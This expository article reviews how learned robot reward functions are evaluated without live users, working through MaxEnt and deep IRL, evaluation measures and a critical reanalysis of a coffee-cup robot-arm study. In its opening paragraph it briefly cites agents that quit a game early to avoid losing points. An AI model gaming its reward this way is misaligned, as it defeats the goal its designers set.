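# Evaluating learned reward functions for robots without live user studies

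## How robots infer rewards and how those rewards are tested

Reward learning is a branch of robotics and machine learning in which a robot estimates from human input what it should try to achieve. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or course of action, and the robot searches for behaviour that earns as high a total as possible. Good reward functions are hard to write. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the examples of a household assistant and a car in busy traffic, and mention agents that left a game early to avoid losing points. In reward learning, a person instead shows, corrects or compares behaviour, and the robot estimates a reward function that would account for what the person did. Reward learning from demonstrations is called inverse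 reinforcement learning (IRL).

Researchers can test a learned reward by letting the robot act on it in front of the person and finding out whether she is content with the result. Many papers use easier tests. They compare the learned reward with one the experimenters wrote themselves or with recorded human behaviour, or they let a computer program stand in for the human. How much these easier tests can establish depends on how the robot inferred its reward.

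### A cup and a laptop

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a desk with a laptop on it, and the owner wants the cup kept away from the laptop in case the coffee spills. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) uses this example with a seven-jointed arm. The *state* is a description of the scene at one moment. In the paper's experiments, it consists of 27 numbers for the positions of the joints and objects, plus the orientation of the end effector, the part of the arm that holds the cup. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions from the start of the movement to its end. A *policy* is the rule by which the robot chooses its next action in each state. An arm like this one usually chooses its actions with a *planner*, a program that takes a reward function, a start and a goal, and searches for the trajectory with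 the highest reward.

Few of the 27 numbers matter to the owner directly. She cares about aspects of the scene that one can compute from them, and such an aspect is a *feature*. Bobu and colleagues define the laptop feature as

φ(s) = max(0.3 − d, 0)

where d is the horizontal distance in metres between the end effector and the laptop. The feature equals 0.3 when the cup is directly above the laptop, 0.2 at a distance of ten centimetres, and zero from thirty centimetres outwards. Two more of their features are the height of the end effector above the table and the tilt of the cup.

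The simplest reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. For a whole trajectory τ,

R(τ) = w₁Φ₁(τ) + w₂Φ₂(τ) + … = w·Φ(τ)

where Φ(τ), the *feature count*, is the sum of the feature's values over the states of the trajectory. To take an invented case, let the laptop feature have a weight of −10. A straight path over the laptop that passes through the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 has a feature count of 0.8 and a reward of −8. A detour that stays thirty centimetres clear has a reward of 0. The planner will choose the detour unless some other feature makes it more than 8 points worse.

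In imitation learning, a robot copies the demonstrated movements instead of inferring a reward. Copying works in situations like those of the demonstrations but tends to fail in others. A reward for keeping away from laptops still applies when somebody moves the laptop. The main reason for learning rewards is the hope that they will transfer to new situations in this way. Tests should therefore check for transfer, since a reward that works only on the desk where the person gave the demonstrations has no advantage over a copied movement.

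### Maximum-entropy IRL

With a linear reward, a policy's expected reward is the weights multiplied by its expected feature counts. A robot that matches the demonstrator's expected feature counts therefore gets the same expected reward, whatever the weights are. This result, from Abbeel and Ng in 2004, gives IRL a target it can compute. Matching the counts does not determine a single behavior, though, because many different mixtures of trajectories have the same average feature counts.

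Maximum-entropy IRL (MaxEnt IRL), which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, settles the choice by a rule of least commitment. Among all probability distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrated feature counts, take the one with the greatest entropy, −Σ P(τ) ln P(τ), which is the most evenly spread. To find it, attach a multiplier to each constraint: a vector w for the matching of the feature counts and a number c for the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to P(τ) to zero gives

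−ln P(τ) − 1 + w·Φ(τ) + c = 0

and hence

P(τ) = exp(w·Φ(τ)) / Z = exp(R(τ)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories. The multipliers have become the weights of the reward. A trajectory's probability rises exponentially with its reward, so the model describes a person who usually does well by her own lights and makes costly mistakes more rarely than cheap ones.

This form of the formula suits settings where each action has a predictable outcome, such as a robot arm that always moves as commanded. Where the same action can have several outcomes, the formula also includes a factor for the probability of the outcomes in each trajectory. The original paper justified that factor with a heuristic argument. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) derived it properly, by showing that the model is the distribution closest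 to the world's dynamics among those that match the demonstrated features.

To fit the weights, one maximises the probability of the demonstrations. Write F for their average feature count. The average log-probability is w·F − ln Z, and the derivative of ln Z with respect to w is the feature count that the model itself expects, E[Φ]. The gradient is therefore

F − E[Φ]

or demonstrated minus expected feature counts. If the demonstrator's cup spends less time near the laptop than the model expects, the laptop weight goes down, and the adjustments stop when the two counts agree. (Bobu and colleagues print the update step with a minus sign in front of this difference. That would suit a cost to be minimised; for a reward, the step adds the difference.)

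A case with only two trajectories shows the arithmetic. Route A goes around the laptop and route B goes over it, and people take route A three times in four. The model requires

exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = 3/4

so exp(R_A − R_B) = 3, and the inferred difference in reward is ln 3, about 1.10. The gradient reaches the same answer by steps. Start with equal rewards, so that the model expects route A half the time. The demonstrated frequency exceeds the expected one by 0.25, and a step of that size raises the reward of route A to 0.25. The model now expects route A 56 per cent of the time, the next step is about 0.19, and so on until the reward settles at 1.10.

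The data determine only the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 1.10 and 0 fit the choices as well as 6.10 and 5, because adding 5 to both multiplies the numerator and denominator of the choice probability by the same number. A planner that maximises the learned reward always goes around the laptop, even though the modelled person goes over it one time in four. It would do the same if the difference were only 0.01.

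Computing E[Φ] is the hard part when there are more than a handful of trajectories. For an arm moving through continuous space, the sum over trajectories becomes an integral that cannot be calculated exactly. Bobu and colleagues estimate it from sampled trajectories, concentrating on those that score well under the current reward. An exact calculation is possible in small worlds with discrete states, but Snoswell and colleagues found that the algorithms published in 2008 and 2010 only approximate it, which the original authors confirmed to them. Snoswell and colleagues' exact version learned better rewards in their experiments. When a paper reports outperforming MaxEnt IRL, part of the margin may therefore come from the approximation in the particular implementation it tested against.

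### A network in place of the weights

A weighted sum can only express preferences that are linear in the features someone thought to include. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the sum with a neural network that takes the description of a state as input and returns its reward. The principle for fitting it remains the same. By the chain rule, the gradient for the network's parameters θ splits into two factors:

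(μ_D − E[μ]) · ∂r/∂θ

Here μ_D is how often the demonstrations visit each state, E[μ] is the expected frequency of visits to that state under the current model, and ∂r/∂θ is how each state's reward changes with the parameters.

In each round of training, the network first assigns a reward to every state. The algorithm solves the decision problem for those rewards to get a policy, then follows that policy forward from the starting state to compute the expected visits to each state. It subtracts these from the demonstrated visits and backpropagates the difference through the network as an error signal. In the two-route case, a state that lies only on route A would receive an error signal of 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 in the first round, and the parameters would shift to raise its reward. If the network consists of a single linear output with no constant term, the method is the same as ordinary MaxEnt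 IRL.

In an early case of testing without people, Wulfmeier and colleagues used grid worlds whose rewards they had defined. The demonstrations came from the optimal policy for those rewards, with 30 per cent random actions mixed in, so even the demonstrator was not human. In one world, each cell is red or blue, and the reward depends on the colours in the surrounding three-by-three block: positive if exactly four of the nine cells are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. A single cell's colour therefore reveals little about the reward. Linear MaxEnt IRL failed on this pattern, while the deep version recovered it accurately, including on new, randomly generated grids. On an older benchmark, where the reward depends on nearness to coloured objects, the deep version needed more demonstrations than a method based on Gaussian processes to reach the same performance.

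Deep MaxEnt IRL needs a lot of data. Wulfmeier and colleagues expected this to matter little for robots that gather data on their own, but it matters a good deal for a robot that learns from its owner, who has to supply every demonstration. Deep MaxEnt IRL became the standard baseline for methods intended to learn from less data.

### Why many rewards fit the same demonstrations

The data in the two-route case determine only one number, the difference in reward between the routes, but a reward with two features has two unknown weights. Suppose route B, which lifts the cup over the laptop, has a laptop count 0.8 higher than route A and a height count 0.5 higher. Any pair of weights that makes route A better by 1.10 then fits the observed choices perfectly. The pair could be a laptop weight of −1.37 and a height weight of zero, a laptop weight of zero and a height weight of −2.20, or any weighted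 average of these two pairs. The robot behaves identically under all of them on this desk. If the laptop is moved under the low route, however, the robot steers clear of it with the first pair of weights but carries the cup low and straight across it with the second.

Neural networks make this worse because they can express far more functions than a weighted sum. Bobu and colleagues point out that a single demonstration of avoiding the laptop is also consistent with a preference for keeping cups upright or for curved movements in general, and that the number of such alternatives grows with the dimension of the state. More varied demonstrations rule out many of these alternatives, but according to *Invariance In Policy Optimisation And Partial Identifiability In Reward Learning* (2022), several reward functions often fit equally well even in the limit of infinite data.

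The maximum-entropy principle determines a unique distribution over trajectories. It determines unique reward weights only if the features vary independently across the possible trajectories, which they don't in the example above, where laptop count and height count rise and fall together. Snoswell and colleagues' claim that the principle leads to a unique reward, and so resolves the ambiguity, therefore holds only under that condition. Even a unique reward can still be wrong about the person if she cares about something outside the chosen set of features.

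Only some of these differences matter for evaluation. Adding a constant to the reward of every trajectory, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, doesn't change which trajectory is best in any situation, but a measure that compares raw numbers would count the change as an error. (Adding a constant to the reward of each *state* is harmless only if all trajectories have the same length; otherwise it favours longer or shorter ones.) The two pairs of weights in the desk example differ in a way that will eventually lead to a damaged laptop, but a measure based only on behaviour in the original scene would give both a perfect score.

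### The measures in use

Most experiments without live users draw on a few measures. In the table, R is the *ground-truth reward*, which the experimenters wrote down and treat as the person's real preference, and R̂ is the learned reward. Lowercase r and r̂ are the rewards of a single state, and w and ŵ are the weights. The planner finds trajectory τ when it optimises R and τ̂ when it optimises R̂. The last column applies only to the scoring; the learner may still have trained on human data.

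| Measure | Formula | Ground-truth reward? | Planner? | Human data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward accuracy | average of (r̂(s) − r(s))² over test states, after rescaling to the range 0 to 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Behaviour accuracy | R(τ̂) / R(τ) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Regret | R(τ) − R(τ̂) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Test probability | exp(βR̂(ξ)) / Σ exp(βR̂(ξ′)) for a held-out trajectory ξ, summed over the alternatives ξ′ | Only if the test trajectories come from it | Only if it produces the test trajectories | Yes, if people supply the test trajectories |
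| Weight alignment | ŵ·w / (‖ŵ‖ ‖w‖) | Yes, as weights on the same features | No | No |

*Reward accuracy* is the most direct of these. Bobu and colleagues draw 10,000 states uniformly from everywhere the arm can reach, rescale the learned and true rewards at those states to run from 0 to 1, and take the mean squared difference between them. Rescaling removes harmless differences in scale and offset. For example, if the true rewards of three states are 0, 1 and 2 and the learned ones are 5, 7 and 9, both sets become 0, 0.5 and 1, and the error is zero. Many of the 10,000 states lie far from any demonstration, which makes this a demanding test of generalisation. It also weights every state equally, so an error in a corner that no sensible trajectory would enter counts as much as an error beside the laptop. A small error can also reverse the order of two nearly tied routes. Some more elaborate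 distances between reward functions also discount *shaping*, a class of changes to individual rewards that leaves the best policy unchanged.

*Behaviour accuracy* and *regret* measure the behaviour that a learned reward produces. The planner optimises the learned reward, and the experimenter scores the resulting trajectory with the true one. Kaufmann and colleagues call this the rollout method and describe it as common in IRL. Bobu and colleagues apply it to 100 random start-goal pairs and report the ratio. Wulfmeier and colleagues report the difference, which they call expected value difference.

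The ratio of the learned trajectory's reward to the best possible reward depends on where zero is set, while regret, the difference between the two, depends on the reward's scale. If the best possible trajectory earns −2 and the learned one −3, the ratio is 1.5 and the regret is 1. Adding 10 to every trajectory's reward changes no preference and leaves the regret at 1, but the rewards become 8 and 7 and the ratio falls to 0.875. Multiplying the original rewards by ten leaves the ratio at 1.5 but raises the regret to 10. A reader therefore needs to know the sign and zero point of the true reward to interpret a ratio. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the conference paper that preceded the 2022 article, all rewards are negative, so a perfect score is 1 and worse scores are higher. Both measures also depend on the planner. A poor trajectory may come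 from a wrong reward or from a planner that failed to optimise a correct one, and the score alone does not distinguish the two.

*Test probability* measures how likely held-out trajectories are under the learned reward, using the MaxEnt formula. It is the only measure in the table that can be computed without a ground-truth reward, because people can supply the trajectories. Bobu and colleagues, who added it in the 2022 article, instead generate 100 optimal trajectories under the true reward. The sum over alternative trajectories again can't be computed exactly, so they approximate it with sets of 100 sampled trajectories for each start and goal. They say their sampling scheme has no theoretical justification but works well in practice.

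The scale of a reward does not change which route the planner chooses, but it has a large effect on the log-probability of observed trips. If three of four new trips use route A and one uses route B, the learned difference of 1.10 gives them a log-probability of −2.25. A reward that is equal for both routes gives −2.77. A reward that is 5 points higher for route A gives −5.03, far worse than the equal reward, even though a robot optimising it would move the cup around the laptop exactly as it would with the learned reward. Bobu and colleagues therefore fit the coefficient β, which stretches or shrinks the learned reward, separately for each model before comparing them. This correction shrinks the difference of 5 to 1.10, which makes the two scores equal.

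*Weight alignment* is the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, whatever their lengths, and about 0.71 when the true weights are (1, 1) and the learned weights are (1, 0). *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the usual choice in earlier work on learning from comparisons, and also reports a ratio like the one used for behaviour accuracy. Alignment is quick to compute because it requires no planning. It applies only when the learner and the ground truth share the same list of features, which excludes a network trained on raw states. Well-aligned weights can also still lead to poor behaviour.

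Relying on any one of these numbers is therefore risky. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, reviewed the measures that human-robot interaction researchers use, sorted most of them into two classes, and showed with a worst-case analysis and examples that both classes can fail to indicate how good the learned behaviour is.

### People as sources, teachers and judges

The phrase "user study" covers several arrangements, which differ in what the person is there to do. One role is to provide data. In the main experiments of Bobu and colleagues, someone familiar with the algorithm moved the arm, and the robot learned from the recorded movements. Recordings that experimenters hold back for testing are also data of this kind. They show what people did, which can differ from what people would like a robot to do. For example, someone who brakes late when driving may want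 to be driven more cautiously. Kaufmann and colleagues list among the known weaknesses of IRL that humans often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would prefer from a machine.

A study participant may also be a teacher, whose success at instructing the robot is itself under study. In their 2020 paper, Bobu and colleagues had twelve people teach features to a simulated arm by dragging it from states where a feature is strong to states where that feature is weak. The participants rated how easy the teaching was and, after seeing a picture of each learned feature, whether the robot had learned it correctly. They did not watch the arm carry out a task using the reward built from those features, so their ratings are evidence about the teaching method. Bobu and colleagues judged the final reward by its distance from the ground truth.

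A *judge* experiences or watches the behaviour that the learned reward produces, and the experimenters measure her response. A live user study of a learned reward needs a judge. One person can hold more than one role, but watching a robot move does not by itself make her a judge. In the method of Wilde and colleagues, a user sees two trajectories and moves a slider to indicate how strongly she prefers one. She is assessing robot behaviour, but the robot chose that pair to learn from her answer, which becomes training data. To judge the outcome, she would have to see what the robot does after learning ends.

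Akalin and Loutfi (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, make a similar distinction, sorting studies by whether they evaluate the algorithm, the user's experience, or both. Their survey also gives practical reasons for leaving users out. Learning through live interaction takes long sessions that tire and bore people and wear out the hardware. A simulation can repeat the same trial as often as researchers like and run much faster than the real world. Kaufmann and colleagues note that in medicine or autonomous driving, safety often prevents researchers from simply running an untested policy to see how it performs. Bobu and colleagues had planned to run their teaching study with the real arm but moved it into a simulator because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

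A program that simulates a person has to predict how humans act and which social norms they follow, which Akalin and Loutfi count among the hard parts of simulating the real world. But according to Wilde and Alonso-Mora, experiments with simulated user input play a major role in the field because a ground truth is available. Experimenters can compute every measure in the table if they wrote the simulated user's reward themselves, whereas they can't compute regret for a real person because they can't observe that person's true reward.

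Each score is relative to the ground-truth reward that the researchers wrote. Wilde and colleagues explain their reward ratio as a measure of how much their imagined user, Alice, likes the robot's trajectory, but in a simulation Alice is a list of weights. Bobu and colleagues chose a ground truth for the arm that gives the tilt of the coffee cup a weight of zero, to check whether a learner can disregard an irrelevant feature. That is a reasonable test of the algorithm, but a robot could pass it perfectly and still pour coffee over the desk. It would take the robot's owner, or at least a participant watching the arm, to object.

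## A robot arm taught by an expert: learned features against deep MaxEnt IRL

Bobu and colleagues used the coffee-carrying arm to compare two ways of learning a reward from raw coordinates. Deep MaxEnt IRL learns the whole reward from demonstrations. Their own method, Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), has the person teach each feature separately, then learns how much each one counts. All the human data in the experiments below came from an expert, someone who knew how the algorithm works. In the conference paper, Bobu and colleagues called this part of the work a sanity check, to be followed by a study with novices.

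### Feature traces

A *feature trace* is a recorded movement of the arm from a state where a feature is strong to a state where it is weak. To teach the laptop feature, the person holds the cup directly above the laptop and moves it outwards until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this in different directions and from different heights. To teach the tilt of the cup, she starts with the cup upside down and turns it upright.

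The expert does not have to rate individual states, which Bobu and colleagues think people do unreliably. The algorithm assumes only that the feature never increases along the trace, so its value at each state should be at least as high as at any later state. A trace of 31 states contains 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 pairs of an earlier and a later state, and ten traces contain 4,650.

The feature itself is a neural network φ that takes the coordinates of the scene and returns one number. For a pair in which s comes before s′, the probability that s has the higher value is

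P(s ≻ s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

and training minimises the sum of −ln P over all the pairs. The formula is the one from the two-route example, with the feature values of two states in place of the rewards of two routes. If the network gives s a value of 1 and s′ a value of 0, the probability is 0.73 and the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. Equal values add 0.69, and values in the wrong order, 0 and 1, add 1.31.

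These comparisons are only between states in the same trace, so a network could satisfy all of them and still give the start of one trace a lower value than the end of another. Bobu and colleagues therefore also pair the starts of different traces with each other, and the ends with each other, and train the network to give both states in a pair the same value. The loss for these pairs is −ln P(s ≻ s′) − ln P(s′ ≻ s). It is lowest, at 1.39, when the two values are equal, and rises to 1.63 when they differ by 1. Ten traces provide only 90 such pairs, so the program repeats each one five times and multiplies its loss by ten. If a trace cannot sensibly run from the feature's maximum to its minimum, the person can enter the percentages of the range at which it starts and ends.

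A trace records the order of the feature values but not the distances between them. The true laptop feature falls in a straight line from 0.3 to zero. A feature that stayed high and then dropped steeply in the last few centimetres would put the states in the same order.

The learned features nevertheless came close to the true ones. Bobu and colleagues tested six features on 10,000 random states and expressed the error as a fraction of an untrained network's error. Four traces were enough for the table and laptop features. A more complicated feature, which discourages passing over or between two objects, needed more traces, and the network learned only its general shape. In one of the six tests, the laptop was in a place where it had never been during training. Irrelevant inputs caused some trouble, because networks that received both positions and orientations picked up accidental correlations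 between them. The experimenters therefore gave each network only one of the two.

### From features to a reward

FERL then treats the learned features like hand-written ones and gives each a weight. Bobu and colleagues tested this in two settings.

In the *online* setting, the robot already has some features and is carrying the cup when the person pushes the arm. The robot compares her push with the most efficient push that would have had the same effect on the features it knows. Suppose it knows only about height and tilt, and she pushes the cup sideways, away from the laptop. Height and tilt stay the same, so the most efficient push is no push at all. The large difference between her push and no push indicates that a feature is missing. The robot asks for traces, trains the new feature and adds it with a weight of zero. It then works out how the original push would have deformed the rest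 of the planned path. It adjusts the new weight according to the difference in feature count between the deformed path and the planned one.

In the *offline* setting, the robot starts with no features. The person teaches them one at a time, then gives a few demonstrations of the whole task. The robot uses these demonstrations to learn the weights of a linear reward with MaxEnt IRL. If the person teaches three features, the robot only has to learn three weights from the demonstrations.

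### The baseline and its demonstrations

The baseline's reward network receives 27 coordinates for the positions of the joints and objects. In the online experiments, it also receives the features the robot already has. The network reduces the coordinates to a single number, and a final layer combines that number with those features. The baseline therefore doesn't have to learn the features that FERL is given at the start.

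The two models are similar in size but are trained on different data. The reward network has two layers of 128 units, and each of FERL's feature networks has two layers of 64. If these are all hidden layers, the reward network has about 20,000 parameters and three feature networks have about 18,000 in total.

For each online task, the expert recorded 20 demonstrations on the real arm. Some were about the missing feature, some about the known one and some about both. When the laptop feature was missing, for example, some demonstrations began far from the laptop, where only height mattered, and others began directly above it. Demonstrations averaged 61 states and traces averaged 31. The conference paper gives 39 for the traces, although its test statistics are identical to four decimal places, so one of the two figures is probably a mistake. With ten recordings each, the baseline had about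 610 states, and FERL had 310 or 390, plus the pushes.

Updating the baseline's network requires the model's expected trajectories, an average over all trajectories weighted by exp(R). As a rough substitute for this average, Bobu and colleagues used a planner that returned one optimised trajectory for each start and goal. In the two-route case, where people go around the laptop three times in four, the planner would return the detour whenever the detour's reward was even slightly higher. The expected frequency of the detour would then be 1 and the gradient 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, so its reward would fall until the planner switched to the other route. The difference between the two rewards would fluctuate around zero instead of settling at 1.10.

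A careful expert is more consistent than the people in that example, and offline FERL takes the same shortcut, so it's not clear that the shortcut favours either method. But it means the baseline only approximates MaxEnt IRL, and Snoswell and colleagues found the same of the original algorithms. Bobu and colleagues say they tried a few training settings for each method and kept the best, without extensive tuning.

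### One missing feature

In each of the three online tasks, the robot knows the tilt of the cup and one other feature. The missing feature is the laptop in the first task and the height above the table in the second. In the third, it is a personal-space feature that extends three times as far in front of a person as to her side. The ground-truth reward ignores the tilt and gives the other two features a weight of 10 each. (Since these features measure things the robot should avoid and all the rewards are negative, the tens must act as penalties.)

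Bobu and colleagues scored the results by reward accuracy on 10,000 states, behaviour accuracy on 100 start-goal pairs, and test probability. For reward accuracy, they varied the number of training recordings up to ten, with ten random seeds for each number. For the other two measures, they trained each method on ten recordings. The conference paper does not mention rescaling the rewards to between 0 and 1 before computing the error, but its identical statistics suggest the analysis already included this step.

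Rescaling rewards by their highest and lowest values makes the error sensitive to extremes. Suppose the true rewards of five states are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and a learned reward matches the first four but gives the last one 4. Rescaling divides the learned rewards by 4, so the three middle values become 0.06, 0.13 and 0.19. The error is then about 0.10, all of it from those three states, whose rewards were right before rescaling. The learned reward still ranks the five states correctly. A network trained on raw coordinates can easily produce an extreme value somewhere among 10,000 states, many of them far from any demonstration. FERL scales its features to a common range during training, which probably makes such outliers rarer. Part of the measured gap may therefore reflect a few extreme values, though those could also mislead a planner.

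FERL was closer to the ground truth at every amount of data. Bobu and colleagues tested the difference with an analysis of variance, whose F statistic compares the variation between methods with the variation not explained by method, task or amount of data. They found a highly significant difference in both the reward error (F(1, 595) = 335.5) and the behaviour ratio (F(1, 596) = 15.0). The test trajectories were also more likely under FERL's rewards, but they give no significance test for this measure.

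The two F statistics imply that the choice of method accounts for 36 per cent of the otherwise unexplained variation in reward error, but only 2.5 per cent of the variation in the behaviour ratio. These percentages are not strictly comparable, because the first concerns variation between training runs and the second concerns variation between start-goal pairs. Still, the advantage is much easier to see in the reward values than in the robot's movements.

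One reason may be that good demonstrations avoid bad states, so the baseline sees few examples of the cup directly above the laptop, whereas every laptop trace starts there. Bobu and colleagues list this among the advantages of traces. The wider coverage counts fully towards reward accuracy, which weights all reachable states equally, but it counts towards behaviour accuracy only where it changes the planned path.

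FERL's error fell steadily as the number of traces grew, while the baseline's showed no such trend. The baseline's results also varied more from seed to seed (F(1, 4) = 12.1, p = .025), though that test appears to rest on six numbers, one standard error for each method in each task. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the baseline's network overfits to its demonstrations, and they concede that more data might solve the problem but would require more effort from the person. The experiment stops at ten demonstrations, so it cannot show whether the baseline would catch up with more, or how many it would need.

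### A reward taught from scratch

The offline experiments remove the known features. The true reward depends on height above the table in the first task. The second task adds the laptop and the third adds personal space, with all features weighted equally. The baseline learns from coordinates alone. At the largest amount of data, the two methods received the recordings listed below. The state counts are estimates based on average lengths of 64 states per demonstration and 31 per trace.

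| Features in the true reward | Baseline | FERL |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10 demonstrations (640 states) | 10 traces, 1 demonstration (374 states) |
| Two | 20 demonstrations (1,280 states) | 20 traces, 2 demonstrations (748 states) |
| Three | 30 demonstrations (1,920 states) | 30 traces, 3 demonstrations (1,122 states) |

FERL again had the lower reward error, with F(1, 535) = 148.8. With enough data, the baseline learned a good reward for the one-feature task, where height is a single coordinate minus a constant. On the other two tasks, it found roughly where the laptop and the person were but didn't learn the right trade-off between the features.

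The behaviour results are weaker. Over all three tasks, Bobu and colleagues found no significant difference between the methods. They suspected the one-feature task was the cause, since both methods did equally well on it, and repeated the analysis without it. This time the difference was significant. They report p = .0097, but their test statistic, F(1, 397) = 5.75, gives a p-value of about .017.

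They had a reason to treat the one-feature task differently, because they had designed it to be easy enough for the baseline. But they dropped it only after seeing a null result, and removing the task on which the methods tie makes it easier to find a difference between them. A better analysis would have kept all the data and tested whether FERL's advantage depends on the task. The p-value of .017 would still have passed if they had halved the usual threshold of .05 to allow for the second attempt. However, the effect is small even on the two tasks that favour FERL, where the choice of method accounts for about 1.4 per cent of the remaining variation in behaviour.

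### Six hundred data points from an expert

The F statistics treat each score as an independent observation, as their degrees of freedom show. In the online experiments, three tasks, two methods and 100 start-goal pairs give 600 behaviour ratios. The analysis estimates four quantities from them (an overall mean, the effect of the method and two differences between tasks), which leaves 596 degrees of freedom. The 595 for reward accuracy is consistent with the same calculation, if ten amounts of data and ten seeds replace the 100 pairs and the analysis also estimates the effect of the amount of data.

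The behaviour ratios describe 600 trajectories, but these apparently come from only six learned rewards, one for each method in each task, and not from different people. If the ten demonstrations used to learn one of those rewards were unhelpful, all 100 of its trajectories would be worse. Testing more start-goal pairs would measure that reward's quality more precisely, but it would not show whether another set of demonstrations would have produced a better reward.

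The reward-accuracy experiment does vary the training data, since the seeds select different subsets of the recordings. But two random subsets of ten from a pool of twenty share five recordings on average, and all the recordings reflect the same expert's idea of an informative demonstration or trace. If she happened to be better at giving traces than demonstrations, FERL would outperform deep MaxEnt IRL with every subset.

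The claim determines what counts as an independent replicate. If the claim is that FERL's reward produces better paths than the baseline's on this desk, a new start-goal pair is a fair replicate. If the claim is that FERL learns better from this expert, a replicate requires new recordings by her. If the claim is that people in general can teach a robot better with traces than with demonstrations, a replicate requires a new person, and this experiment has only one. Treating repeated measurements of one unit as separate units is called pseudoreplication. It makes p-values much too small for the broader claim, although they can be accurate for the narrow one.

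The reward comparisons also kept the scene fixed. They used the ordinary laptop feature, with the laptop in the same place for training and testing. Bobu and colleagues moved the laptop only when they evaluated features on their own. When they write that FERL's rewards generalise better, they mean that the rewards are more accurate at arm positions far from the training data. They did not test whether the rewards stay accurate on a rearranged desk, although handling such changes was the main reason for learning a reward.

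### Was it a fair comparison?

Bobu and colleagues took care to make the comparison fair. They chose deep MaxEnt IRL as the baseline because they considered it the state of the art among methods that need no hand-written features. They gave it the known features and roughly twice as many states per recording. They also varied the starts and goals of its demonstrations and made sure that some demonstrations isolated each feature.

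They also tried a second baseline, a linear MaxEnt IRL model on top of one to ten random features, which are the outputs of untrained networks. Deep MaxEnt IRL consistently beat it, so they reported only deep MaxEnt IRL, the stronger baseline, in the main experiments. Random features are easy to beat, however, and this result doesn't show how a linear model would do with good features.

Two objections remain that extra demonstrations don't answer. The first is that the ground truth is a weighted sum of features like those FERL is taught. In the offline tasks, the expert teaches exactly the features in the true reward, and the learner then looks for a weighted sum of them, so the true reward is among the candidates once the features are accurate. The baseline, deep MaxEnt IRL, has to search all the functions its network can express, with no information that the true reward is a sum of two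 or three simple terms. Deep MaxEnt IRL had its own advantage on the coloured grid where Wulfmeier and colleagues introduced it. The true reward there was not a weighted sum of the features, and deep MaxEnt IRL did well while the linear method failed.

The result still isn't trivial, because FERL had to learn the shape of each feature from coordinates, and the personal-space feature is not a simple one. People may well care about a handful of things they can name and demonstrate, but their preferences could also include something they never thought to teach, or a combination that is not a sum. For instance, a person might mind the cup being high only when it is full. FERL could learn this only if she taught "high and full" as a feature of its own. Bobu and colleagues say the method also works with a non-linear combination, but they tested only the linear one. They also did not run an experiment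 in which the ground truth contains a feature that nobody teaches, which would show how badly FERL fails when its assumption is wrong.

The other objection is that the methods receive different kinds of human input, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the learning algorithm from the effect of the information it was given. A trace is in effect labeled, because the person specifies that she is teaching one particular feature and that it decreases from start to end. A 31-state trace therefore yields 465 comparisons between states, whereas a 61-state demonstration, as Bobu and colleagues point out, shows only that the trajectory as a whole is good. Giving the baseline twice as many states does not make up for this difference.

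This matters less for a practical question, because someone who wants to teach a robot with little effort cares mainly about which procedure works better. But the budget should then be measured in the person's time or effort, and by that measure the comparison favours FERL less than the number of states suggests. In the three-feature task, the expert made 33 recordings for FERL and 30 for the baseline. The FERL recordings were shorter, but she also had to know which three features to teach.

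Explaining why FERL wins would require a baseline that also trains on the traces, which the experiments lack. One could add the 465 comparisons per trace to the training of a single reward network, for example by having an inner layer predict them. If that network did as well as FERL, the traces would explain FERL's advantage. If it did worse, learning the features before the weights would have some value of its own. A linear model with the true, hand-written features would also have shown how much error remains when the features are perfect. The experiments do show that an expert who knows which features matter can pass that knowledge on through traces, and that a network does not learn it from a few dozen demonstrations alone.

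### The same desk in 2025 and 2026

Bobu has since moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three later papers she co-authored use similar scenes. None of them repeats the comparison between FERL and deep MaxEnt IRL, but they show which parts of the protocol have changed.

*Masked IRL*, by Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), is the closest study. A different arm hands over a coffee mug on a desk with a laptop and a person nearby, and the state consists of 19 numbers. Each demonstration comes with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", and a large language model marks which of the 19 numbers are relevant to that instruction. During training, the method adds random noise to the irrelevant numbers one at a time and penalises the reward network if its output changes. The baseline is a MaxEnt IRL network that receives the same demonstrations and instructions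 without this penalty.

This design answers part of the objection about unequal input. Both methods learn from the same recordings, and the experimenters can separately vary the added information, which is the list of relevant numbers. Hwang and colleagues also test a version with perfect lists and a version that deletes the numbers marked as irrelevant. The deleting version beats the baseline when the lists are perfect but does poorly when the language model writes them, whereas the version with the penalty does well in both cases. They can therefore separate the effect of having the information from the effect of how the learner uses it. On average, the baseline needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match their method. The test trajectories also include new arrangements of the objects, which the FERL reward comparisons lacked.

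The ground-truth reward is still a weighted sum, now of five features, each with a weight of 1, −1 or 0. That makes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences, excluding the case where every weight is 0. The instructions are written from these features, so the language model only has to recognise what the experimenters had in mind when they defined the reward.

The main measure in simulation is the *win rate*, which is how often the learned reward ranks the one with the higher true reward first when comparing two test trajectories. It depends only on the order of the two, so an extreme value elsewhere can't distort it as it can distort the rescaled error. But misordering two nearly equal trajectories lowers the win rate as much as misordering a safe one and a disastrous one.

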